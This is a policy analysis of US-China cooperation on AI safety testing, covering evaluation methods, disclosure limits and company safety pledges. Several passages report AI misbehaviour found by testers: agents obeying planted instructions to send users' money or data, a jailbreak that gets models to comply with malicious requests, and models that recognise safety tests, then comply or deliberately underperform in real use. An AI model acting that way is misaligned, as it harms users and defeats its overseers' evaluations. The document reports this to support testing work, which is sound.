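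The nearest thing to joint safety research is the exchange of testing methods that Bessent said he expected. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), it would cover tests of advanced models before their release and ways of keeping human judgement in command. Officials would be cooperating on protocols if they compared written procedures, and on evaluations if they described how to get the most out of a model. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, so officials are unlikely to have much freedom to share evaluation techniques.

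### The security case, and the case that research leaks anyway

Opponents of joint research can point out that the leader has more to lose. If both sides share everything they know, the side that knows more gives away more, and on frontier models that is probably still the United States. Papers also leave out much of what makes a method work, such as which experiments failed and which settings to try first. A visiting engineer can learn these details in a week of conversation, and export officials can't inspect what the engineer remembers.

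Existing safeguards are not designed to assess whether a given safety technique would also make a model more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues describe how universities check foreign partners against sanctions lists and look for military links, while export rules restrict particular items, such as some encryption software.

Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing strengthened both China's AI industry and the world's, so its net effect on the American lead is hard to calculate. The laboratory opened in 1998, and its first director, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, which gives the opponents' argument some support. In 2015 a team at the laboratory introduced residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. Microsoft published the design, and developers everywhere used it, including Microsoft's American competitors.

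Supporters of cooperation reply that most safety research is public anyway. Chinese companies learned RLHF from published papers, without a joint project. The risk depends on how much extra knowledge cooperation passes on. Suppose Chinese engineers would need 12 months to discover a technique on their own. If the American team was going to publish it in two months, working on it jointly gives China a two-month head start. If an American company would have kept it secret, the head start is 12 months. The overall American lead shrinks by less, because one technique is only a small part of a model.

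This reply is strong for academic work but much less convincing for the leading companies, which keep many of their methods private. It also depends on publication being harmless, and the argument might equally justify publishing less. RLHF, for example, reached Chinese developers because OpenAI chose to describe it publicly.

Former American officials told the South China Morning Post in July that AI safety talks also give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). They may well be right, but their argument is public, so Chinese officials can read it too. If each side joins mainly to study the other, both will send people who listen carefully but share little.

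On balance, the security case against joint work on training methods and elicitation is persuasive, because a leak would help the rival and could not be undone. The case against shared definitions and joint research on verification is much weaker, because that knowledge is either already public or does little to improve a model, and each government benefits if the other has it.

### Practical limits

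The simplest safeguard is for both teams to agree at the start to publish all their results and code. Neither then gains a private advantage over the other, and outsiders can look for backdoors. The rule also helps the teams choose a subject, because a project is too sensitive to share if either government would object to seeing the results in print. Publication also gives the results to third countries and criminals, which is acceptable for a method of counting chips but not for a list of ways around a model's safeguards.

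Researchers can also work on toy models, which are small enough for either side to train in a day or so. A team with a method for detecting false claims about training data can test it on such a model first, without revealing anything about frontier models. The results may not carry over to large models, because companies train those on thousands of chips at once and some behaviours appear only in large models.

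Neither side needs to hand over the parameters of a frontier model. Each can run the shared code on its own machines and report only the agreed results. This is not quite enough for research on verification, because a team could report false results. To guard against that, the host could supply the computer and let the visitors inspect it beforehand, much as the Open Skies Treaty did with aircraft.

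Access can grow in stages. In 1992 Hecker and his Russian colleagues drew up a long list of problems to work on, mostly about nuclear weapons. Hecker heard that White House staff threw their copy away. The US energy secretary at first approved only basic science, so the laboratories started with physics experiments and conferences on computer modelling. They eventually covered almost everything on the list.

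An AI version could copy the 1988 design. Each country would train one small model on its own soil and declare how much computing power it had used. A team from the other country would check the figure with its own published tools. In the next round, the hosts would secretly run some extra training, and the visitors would try to find it. If they succeeded, the two sides could move to a larger cluster with older chips that neither considers secret. A working frontier data center would come last, if at all, because visitors there would see the hardware and security arrangements that both governments most want to hide.

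## Sharing and recognising each other's safety tests

American and Chinese institutes already test AI models for dangerous abilities, so their governments could cooperate on safety evaluations without starting a joint research project. What each would reveal depends on how closely they cooperated, which could range from trading general advice on test design to accepting each other's verdicts on new models.

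### How a safety evaluation works

A July 2026 test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 illustrates the usual steps. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran it with its counterpart in the US Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The details come from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Testers begin with a task that resembles a real danger, in this case an attack on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

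The testers also need access to the model. Any customer can send it questions and read the answers. Someone who has the parameters can do much more, such as retrain the model or examine its internal calculations. A developer can also let testers use a version without the normal safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI used such versions of the American models in their comparison because they wanted to know the most the models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

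The next step is elicitation, in which testers try to draw out what the model can do. They connect it to software that lets it run commands, they try different instructions, and they decide how long it may work. Kimi K3 had a limit of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. If testers put in too little effort, a dangerous model can look safe.

Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven out of ten for the strongest closed models. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 2% to 40%. Even a low success rate can be worrying, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰,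 or about 65%.

Finally, the testers state what the score supports. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. They did not claim that it could break into a well-defended bank. The simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off an alarm, and deliberately included a path for the attacker.

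### A ladder of cooperation

Two governments could cooperate on such tests in five ways. The table lists them in order of the trust they require.

| Form of cooperation | What each side discloses | What it can withdraw | What it cannot withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exchange methods** | How it designs, runs and scores tests | Future advice | Techniques the rival has learned |
| **Run the same test separately** | The tasks and scoring rules | Its participation | The tasks, which the rival's developers could train on |
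| **Exchange results** | How capable or unsafe its models are | Future results | Results it has sent |
| **Test each other's models** | Access to a model, perhaps before release | The access | Answers the testers have recorded |
| **Recognise each other's results** | The evidence behind each result | Its acceptance of future results | The effects of a dangerous model it wrongly accepted |

Exchanging methods carries little risk if the two sides leave out their best elicitation techniques, which can change a score noticeably. CAISI (2026) reports that its scores on a common programming test tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and token limits. A government could disclose its token limit and number of attempts but keep its instructions and software private. The rival could then judge how hard the testers had tried without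 learning their techniques.

Having each side run the same test separately works best on an open-weight model, because both can download identical copies. If their scores differ, the difference must come from their methods or from chance. Each side learns how far to trust the other's measurements without revealing anything about its private models. American seismologists lacked this kind of calibration when they overestimated the yields of Soviet nuclear tests.

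Exchanging results is more sensitive, since a rival can learn from a high score on an unreleased model what its developer has achieved. Results are also easy to lie about when nobody else can reproduce them. Testing each other's models reduces the scope for lying but lets the rival collect answers for distillation. The model's developer can limit this by capping the number of questions and keeping the model on its own computers.

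When a government accepts a rival's test result instead of running its own test, the main risk is missing a dangerous model rather than disclosing sensitive information. The government can resume testing later, but it cannot recall a model whose parameters are already on the internet.

### What allied institutes already do

Allied institutes have taken most of the steps on the ladder. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the ten members of an international network founded in 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice for outside testers, which includes advice on elicitation. The guide is public, so Chinese testers can read it too.

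The network has also run joint exercises. For the first, in November 2024, institutes tested the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

The third exercise tested agents. One part, led by Singapore, used 79 tasks on fraud and 79 on leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). The tools were simulated, so an agent could not send real money or messages. In one type of task, the agent had to read a file for a harmless purpose, but the file contained a planted instruction to send the user's money or private data to someone else. The agent failed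 if it obeyed the instruction or refused the harmless task.

Two other models graded the agents, as did people who knew the languages. The institutes then calculated how often the human and model graders disagreed about whether an agent had passed. This matters because a government that receives a score from abroad needs to know whether a person or a machine awarded it. Seah and colleagues identify the models only by letters because the aim was to improve the tests rather than to rank products. Rivals could anonymise models in the same way.

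Britain led a separate part on cyberattacks. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran it, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The United States is not among the participants that Seah and colleagues list, but it remained active in the network. CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025 and said afterward that it would continue to advocate for American interests in the network (CAISI, 2026).

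The American and British institutes went further in late 2024, when they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, with the companies' permission. Their results for o1 show why accepting a partner's score is risky. On the American institute's 40 cybersecurity challenges, o1 solved 45% and the best comparison model 35%. On the British institute's apprentice-level challenges, o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model 46%. Two governments that each relied on a different one of these tests would have reached opposite conclusions about whether o1 was an advance.

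Companies can also test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2025, using public models with some safeguards relaxed. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that they nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models in 2026. If two companies in the same country find this hard to arrange, rival governments will probably find it harder.

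### China's place outside the network

China has not joined the network, and no Chinese institute appears among the participants in its joint exercises, although the third one tested models in Mandarin. In early 2025 China's part in such work was still uncertain, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*

The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's self-declared counterpart to foreign safety institutes, held a closed-door meeting in Shanghai in July 2026 for more than 70 people, including members of American and British delegations. Participants discussed evaluation methods and mutual recognition of standards, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Andrew Yao presented his Tsinghua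 team's work on safety tests and automated evaluation, and argued that shared standards and reproducible tests build trust.

Chinese institutes have enough experience to take part in a joint exercise. In a July 2025 report, the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested American and Chinese models for seven kinds of frontier risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and self-replication. It concluded that none had crossed its red lines. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the Chinese government is also developing its own test, which covers problems such as data leaks and false answers. Those problems matter to consumers but are a less useful starting point for talks about dangers that cross borders.

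The American institute would be an awkward partner. In 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its duties, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include assessing "adversary" systems and working to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". Chinese officials could reasonably question whether a standard written with this body would really be shared.

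### Who can test whose models

The United States doesn't need China's cooperation to test most Chinese models. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow planted instructions that diverted them from their task.

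These are serious weaknesses, and fixing them would help Chinese users as much as anyone. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the findings by declaring that "American AI dominates", and the same announcement included a complaint that DeepSeek repeated Communist Party narratives. This made the safety findings easier for Beijing to dismiss as propaganda.

Later American evaluations were more restrained. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud chips, using the settings DeepSeek recommended. It first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check it had set up the model correctly.

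CAISI combined the results using a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)).

It then fits these values to the results and converts them into points. Each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek was eight months behind.

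Chinese testers can't test the best American models the same way. They don't have the weights, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China. A tester with an account in another country would reach only the public version, with its safeguards on, and the company could read the test questions. Chinese testers can fully test open-weight American models such as Amazon's Ergo, but these are less capable than the best American models.

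This asymmetry weakens the case for a trade, because Washington already gets much of what it might ask Beijing to provide. But it lacks access before release. Open-weight models are easiest to test after release, when it is too late to keep them from criminals. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 to customers on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the parameters by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on July 23, and the way Moonshot hosted the model had limited them to a few cyber tests. If they had found a severe danger, they would have had four days to persuade a Chinese company to change its plans.

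China could offer earlier access to its models in return for access to closed American ones, but American companies would worry about distillation and might refuse. Chinese labs could also stop publishing their parameters, which would end the American advantage without any agreement.

### What became of the November 2026 plan

In his November 10 speech, Bessent said he expected an exchange on testing, which would cover only methods, not results or access to models. The Straits Times reported that he spoke of sharing "best practices". A Chinese news report, *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), used a phrase closer to "testing norms" or "specifications". The difference could matter because a specification can become a rule, while a best practice is advice.

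Neither government had announced such an exchange by early December. After meeting Xi on November 19, Trump told NBC that "at least minimum guardrails" would be good, but that he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance. In AsiaOne's report of an interview the next day, Bessent discussed human control of military AI and restrictions on chips but did not mention testing.

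Officials may have exchanged documents privately. If they did not, it was probably because testing was a minor item at a summit dominated by trade. Difficulty is a less likely reason, since the network's guide is already public and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has described its own approach at international meetings. If testing was simply a low priority, it would be easy to revive at a lower level, where the two institutes could start by running one public test on one open-weight model.

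### What to share from a cyber test

Both countries fear attacks on their networks, so cyber tests are a natural subject for an exchange, but the tests contain information that would help an attacker. Even friendly institutes limit what they tell each other. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) argues that the two institutes should share some kinds of information with the international network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, addresses biological tests in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which proposes separate levels of disclosure for the public, trusted experts and the developer alone.

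A rival government is neither the public nor a trusted expert. The table below applies this kind of sorting to the test of Kimi K3.

| Detail | Share with a rival? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose and conclusion** | Yes | The score means little without them |
| **General design, such as 32 steps and no defenders** | Yes | It shows how far the result applies |
| **Token limit and number of attempts** | Yes | They show how hard the testers tried |
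| **Score of a public model** | Yes | The rival could measure it anyway |
| **Score of an unreleased model** | Only under a specific agreement | It reveals the developer's progress |
| **The simulated network and its flaws** | No | Developers could train on them, and attackers could practise |
| **The best instructions and supporting software** | No | They could make any model a better attacker |
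| **A way around a model's safeguards** | Only with its developer | The developer can repair it, but others could exploit it |
| **A new flaw in real software** | With the software's maker first | Users are in danger until the maker repairs it |

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends similar limits. It suggests describing how testers built a sensitive set of questions, and perhaps giving artificial examples, instead of sharing the questions. It also recommends withholding a large part of each test, because models that have seen the questions in training will get misleadingly high scores.

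Some of the most useful cyber tests are already public. Besides The Last Ones, UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 a test from Carnegie Mellon University called ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the best models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. A Chinese institute could repeat this test on the same model without receiving anything secret.

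A test result that seems safe to share can still help attackers choose their tools. When UK AISI and CAISI published the finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, they warned defenders what to expect but also showed criminals which model to try. Publishing was probably still right, because criminals could have discovered this in an afternoon, while a hospital's security staff might not have checked.

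### Selective reporting

A government that receives only test results can be misled even if every number is accurate, because the sender may run 20 tests and report the five that suit it. DeepSeek's own choice of tests made its V4 model look about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI's tests, some of which were not public, put it level with a model released eight months earlier. V4 scored within three points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics tests, but on a private programming test it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. DeepSeek may have just reported the tests most developers use, but someone who saw only its results would have underestimated the gap by six months.

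To prevent selective reporting, governments can choose the tests before anyone sees the results, as CAISI says it did for DeepSeek V4. Two governments could each choose half of the tests, exchange lists and agree to report every score, including failed runs. A government could still hide an entire model, so the agreement should also specify which models it covers, such as all models that companies have released to the public.

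Governments report selectively too. The United States publishes the weaknesses of Chinese models but keeps many details of its evaluations of American models secret. Cato Institute (2026) accepts that some details could help attackers, but warns that the secrecy invites suspicion that companies win approval through political connections. Chinese officials, who have less reason than Americans to trust the US government, will surely suspect the same.

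### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead honest testers if the model behaves differently when it detects one. Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when they are being evaluated (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). Developers have observed the same ability in American models. A model that recognises a safety test may refuse a dangerous request during the test but comply when a customer makes the same request. It may also underperform, leading testers to underestimate what it can do.

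Testers can check for the first problem by presenting the same request in two forms, one that resembles a test and one that resembles ordinary work. If a model refuses 95% of requests in the first form and 70% in the second, the higher figure is a poor guide to how it behaves in use. Making tests realistic is difficult. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that their imitation tools, which prevented accidents, also made the tests less realistic.

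The best way to detect hidden ability is to retrain the model briefly on similar tasks and test it again. A sudden large improvement suggests that the ability was already there. This requires the model's parameters or the developer's help, so American testers can try it on Kimi, but Chinese testers can't try it on Claude or GPT. Comparisons of results should therefore state what access the testers had, because a reassuring score is weaker evidence if they could only ask the model questions.

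### What mutual recognition would require

Mutual recognition means each side accepts the other's test results instead of repeating the tests. It is common in trade, where a laboratory in the exporting country can certify a radio or a toy for sale abroad. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade encourages governments to accept each other's results, but only if they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. In practice, recognition requires equivalent standards, accredited testers and monitoring of products after approval.

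The two countries have no standards for dangerous AI abilities comparable to the frequency limits for radios. No American or Chinese rule sets how many of the 32 steps in The Last Ones a model must complete to be too dangerous to release, and CAISI's agreements with American developers are voluntary. Without a pass mark, one government can accept that the other measured a score correctly, but it has no pass or fail result to recognise.

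Accreditation bodies check whether a laboratory has competent staff and reliable methods. The main American and Chinese bodies already recognise each other's work for ordinary products through an international arrangement, but it does not cover tests for AI-assisted cyberattacks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory builds models as well as testing them, so its independence would also be a problem. American policy is moving away from such recognition even for simple electronics. In May 2025 the Federal Communications Commission voted to stop recognising test laboratories that China's government owns or controls.

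Surveillance would be the hardest part to build. A safety inspector can buy a toy from a shop and compare it with the approved sample, but a company can change a closed model without telling anyone. Open-weight models are easier because anyone can check that a published file is identical to the one the laboratory tested. For closed models, inspectors would need a way to confirm which version customers are using. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western authors, discusses how to turn such promises into claims that outsiders can check, but says the methods vary in maturity.

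Recognition has been slow even between allies that had all three elements. The United States and the European Union agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but that part of the agreement did not take effect until 2017. Drug companies wanted recognition because it would spare them a second inspection. Leading American AI companies have no comparable reason to press for recognition in China, where they don't sell their models.

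A government could instead accept a rival's results provisionally and repeat a random sample of the tests. Suppose a Chinese institute reports 100 results for an open-weight model and has falsified 20 of them. If American testers repeat ten of the tests at random, and can tell a false result from chance variation, they have about a 90% chance of finding at least one falsified result. They would save most of the work and could return to full testing as soon as they found a problem. Chinese testers could repeat American tests only if the model were open-weight or its developer gave them access.

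## Chinese companies and the 2024 Seoul safety commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to hold back any model whose dangers they could not contain. One was Zhipu AI of Beijing, now called Z.ai, so the pledge covered both American and Chinese developers. The pledge comes closer to restraint on AI development than a hotline or an exchange of testing methods, and it needed no treaty. Three Chinese companies have now signed, but none appears to have published the safety framework it promised.

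### What the signatories promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on May 21, 2024. AGORA's online collection of AI policies reproduces the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agrees to assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also agrees to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain how it chose them. It agrees to describe how it will keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard is good enough, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

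For example, a company might decide that a model is intolerable if it can guide someone without scientific training through making a known biological weapon. If a new model can do this, the company adds filters and tests it again. If people can still get the instructions out of the model, the company does not release it.

Each company also had to publish a framework explaining all this by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anyone can easily check whether a company has published its framework, but it is much harder for outsiders to tell whether the company follows it.

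Signatories choose their own thresholds and may change their approach later if they explain the change publicly. They share sensitive details with "trusted actors" such as their home governments, so Zhipu would report to the Chinese government and OpenAI to the US government, and neither government would learn more about the other's companies than the public does. The duty to halt is stricter because it has no exception for a company whose competitors continue.

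### The record of the Chinese signatories

Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers approached Chinese companies besides Zhipu before the summit, but only Zhipu signed. The official list of signatories, in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), grew on February 7, 2025, days before the Paris summit. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified the new signatories as Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI.

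| Company | Signed at or after Seoul | Published framework |
|---|---|---|
| **Zhipu AI (Z.ai)** | May 2024 | None by June 2026 |
| **MiniMax** | February 2025 | None by December 2025 |
| **01.AI** | February 2025 | None by December 2025 |

Zhipu has given contradictory accounts of its compliance. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, the company said it had published a framework and was implementing it. In the survey for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), it said it had not yet published one. The second answer is probably right, because METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists Zhipu among the signatories without a framework in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In 2025 the company may have been thinking of some other document, or may have wanted to look compliant.

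Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it had a safety team of more than ten technical staff, could withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, and had practised an emergency response. It also reported a round-the-clock arrangement for contacting government agencies, which an incident channel between the two countries would need. In the 2025 survey, Zhipu said it had a written policy of telling a regulator if a model exceeded the company's limit for unacceptable risk, even if the company never released the model. OpenAI said it had no such policy. However, Zhipu has never published its limit, so a rival government cannot judge it.

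### The record of the American signatories

By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the eleven American signatories had done so. Of the other two, Inflection AI had published nothing and IBM had only summarised its existing practices. Three of the six signatories from outside the United States and China had also published frameworks. The other three, including France's Mistral, had not, so Chinese companies were not the only ones that failed to publish.

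The promise also required less new work from some American companies. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic had published its first policy in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. Zhipu would have had to write a framework from scratch, and no competitor in China had published one.

The American frameworks do contain thresholds. OpenAI's has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards against misuse and theft, and one that reaches Critical can require a halt to development. Google DeepMind sets warning markers slightly below its most serious thresholds. xAI defines a catastrophe as an event with more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But most of the thresholds are verbal descriptions, so a company has considerable freedom to decide whether a model has crossed one.

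A published safety framework can still be weak. The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies, and their marks for safety frameworks ranged from B− for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. xAI, which has a framework, got a D, only slightly better than the D− for Z.ai, which has none. The experts noted that no procedure connects xAI's thresholds to its decisions about releasing models, so crossing a threshold might not affect a release.

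American companies have also weakened the part of the pledge that matters most for restraint. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or dropped promises to pause unilaterally as a model approaches a danger threshold, in some cases because competitors might not pause. Anthropic made its change in February 2026, in the third major version of its policy. In an April revision, the safeguards it promises to adopt by itself are less demanding than those it recommends for the whole industry. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards to account for risks that other developers' models already create, provided it says so publicly, does not add to the overall risk and stays more protective than the other developers. A poorly safeguarded Chinese model could therefore give American companies a reason to weaken their own safeguards.

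The Seoul text permits revisions if a company explains them, but a promise to halt only if competitors also halt is much weaker than the one the companies made in 2024. American companies have a far better record on publication than Chinese companies. However, the American companies have moved away from their promise to halt, while the Chinese companies have never said publicly how they would keep theirs.

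American companies can no longer abandon their frameworks, because California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The law turns part of a voluntary promise into a legal duty, though the companies can still rewrite their frameworks.

### The Chinese commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge of their own, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and all three Chinese companies that have signed the Seoul text. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry organised the pledge. The table compares the Seoul text with the English version of the pledge in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024).

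| | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing** | Assess severe risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training | Have experts attack models before each release or update, and test large models in fields such as health care, finance and law |
| **Thresholds** | Say when a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain why | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
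| **Transparency** | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks, with no deadline |
| **Halting** | Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot be kept below the thresholds | No provision |
| **Open-source models** | No separate provision | Adopt appropriate safety measures |

The two texts have much in common, including some wording, and Singer thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones. The Chinese text says more about protecting data and computer systems. It also covers open-source models, an important addition because Chinese companies publish the parameters of many of their best models. But a company could comply fully with the Chinese text and still release a model it knew to be extremely dangerous, as long as it had tested the model and disclosed the risk.

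Singer suggests an economic reason for leaving out red lines: Beijing wanted AI to strengthen the economy and, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, did not want to appear to be overregulating again. Another possible explanation is that Chinese officials expect to make such decisions themselves, and have less need for a company's promise to stop because they can order it to. That power may be enough to protect people in China, but Washington would still not know which discovery would lead Beijing to act.

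The alliance's involvement gives the Chinese text some official weight. The alliance's working groups made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Singer also sees a habit in China of launching a domestic version of an idea before joining the international one. China announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement on AI risks that Britain organised. MiniMax and 01.AI fit this pattern, since they signed the Chinese text in December and the Seoul text in February. The other 14 companies had not signed the Seoul text by the end of 2025.

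There is little evidence about later compliance. The Future of Life Institute dates the latest version of the Chinese commitments to July 2025, and the passages it quotes on risk baselines and open-source models closely match the original. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers, asked whether China's institutions showed a serious commitment or "mostly talk". A reader objected in a comment that DeepSeek and other major companies had disclosed that same month how they had carried out the commitments. The reader added that a supposed second round of promises was only the alliance's plan for future work, which companies had not signed. If the reader is right about the disclosures, Chinese companies did more than sign, but they still fell short of what the Seoul commitments required, because the index found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai as of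 June 2026.

Chinese developers do not seem to think they should fill this gap themselves. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on conversations around a large AI conference in Shanghai, found that the leading labs generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules. The experts behind the index called this attitude "complete passivity". Under China's system, however, a company that obeys a strict regulator may be as safe as one that writes its own policy, and the experts received a summary of Chinese regulation to help them account for this. Still, the system does not prevent developers from publishing danger thresholds, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory showed when it tested models against its own red lines in 2025.

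### Company pledges as a first step between states

Company pledges are quick to arrange and carry little risk for governments. The United States revealed no technology by letting its companies sign in Seoul, and the companies could withdraw at any time. Singer compared such pledges to "temporary scaffolding" that companies on both sides could put up until their governments built something permanent.

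If a single company halted development, its country would lose little ground. For example, if the leading American developer stopped for six months and a second American company was one month behind it, the second company would soon take the lead, and the United States would lose only one month relative to China. The company that stopped would end up five months behind its domestic competitor. The country could recover from this, but the company could be ruined, which explains why companies attach conditions to their promises. Beijing would also learn almost nothing about Washington's intentions from the halt, because the American government would have given up very little.

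Companies, like states, therefore face a first-mover problem. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each offer depended on several companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on identical terms that outsiders could verify. None of the companies offered to go first. Such statements may help governments that want to negotiate a joint pause, but they are very different from what Osgood proposed.

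Companies also have reasons to sign that have little to do with restraint. The 17 Chinese signatories wrote that such commitments are "key to earning the trust of the global community", which a company selling abroad would want anyway. The hosts also benefited, and the UK government drew attention to the signatories from China and the United Arab Emirates when it announced the Seoul pledge. A company gets this publicity on the day it signs, but it has to write its framework later, and few customers will notice if it never does.

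Another weakness is that the commitments do not cover every leading developer. Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model in December 2026, was not among the 20 companies on the Seoul list at the end of 2025 or the first 17 to sign the Chinese text. Even perfect compliance by Zhipu would not have restrained Moonshot. Only a government can bind all the developers in its country, including those that would rather not sign.

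Voluntary restraint can still affect what companies release. According to the index, Anthropic judged its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, too consequential to release without strong restrictions. The Seoul text calls for this sort of decision, although nothing shows that the pledge caused it. Anthropic had already built the model, so its decision limited who could use Mythos but did not slow the race to develop such models.

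### Zhipu on the Entity List

On January 15, 2025, the US Commerce Department announced that it was adding Zhipu to the Entity List, which means American suppliers need a licence to sell it controlled goods or technology. Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments about eight months earlier, and its framework was due in a few weeks. The rule covers Zhipu and nine related entities, and officials are to refuse licences by default (Federal Register, 2025).

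The official reason was that the ten entities "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" through advanced AI research. The notice gives no details of this work and does not mention the Seoul commitments. In a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*, Zhipu replied that the decision "lacks factual basis" and would not materially affect its business. It added that it would keep competing internationally while following the highest safety standards.

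The simplest reading is that the listing and the pledge were unrelated. A company can test its chatbot carefully and also do military work, and export officials have to judge the military work. The same rule listed a Chinese company that was helping to develop chip-making equipment, and TechCentral reported that the announcement coincided with new restrictions on advanced chips in the last days of the Biden administration. There is also a good argument that a safety pledge shouldn't protect anyone from export controls, since the companies with the most to hide would then be the most eager to sign.

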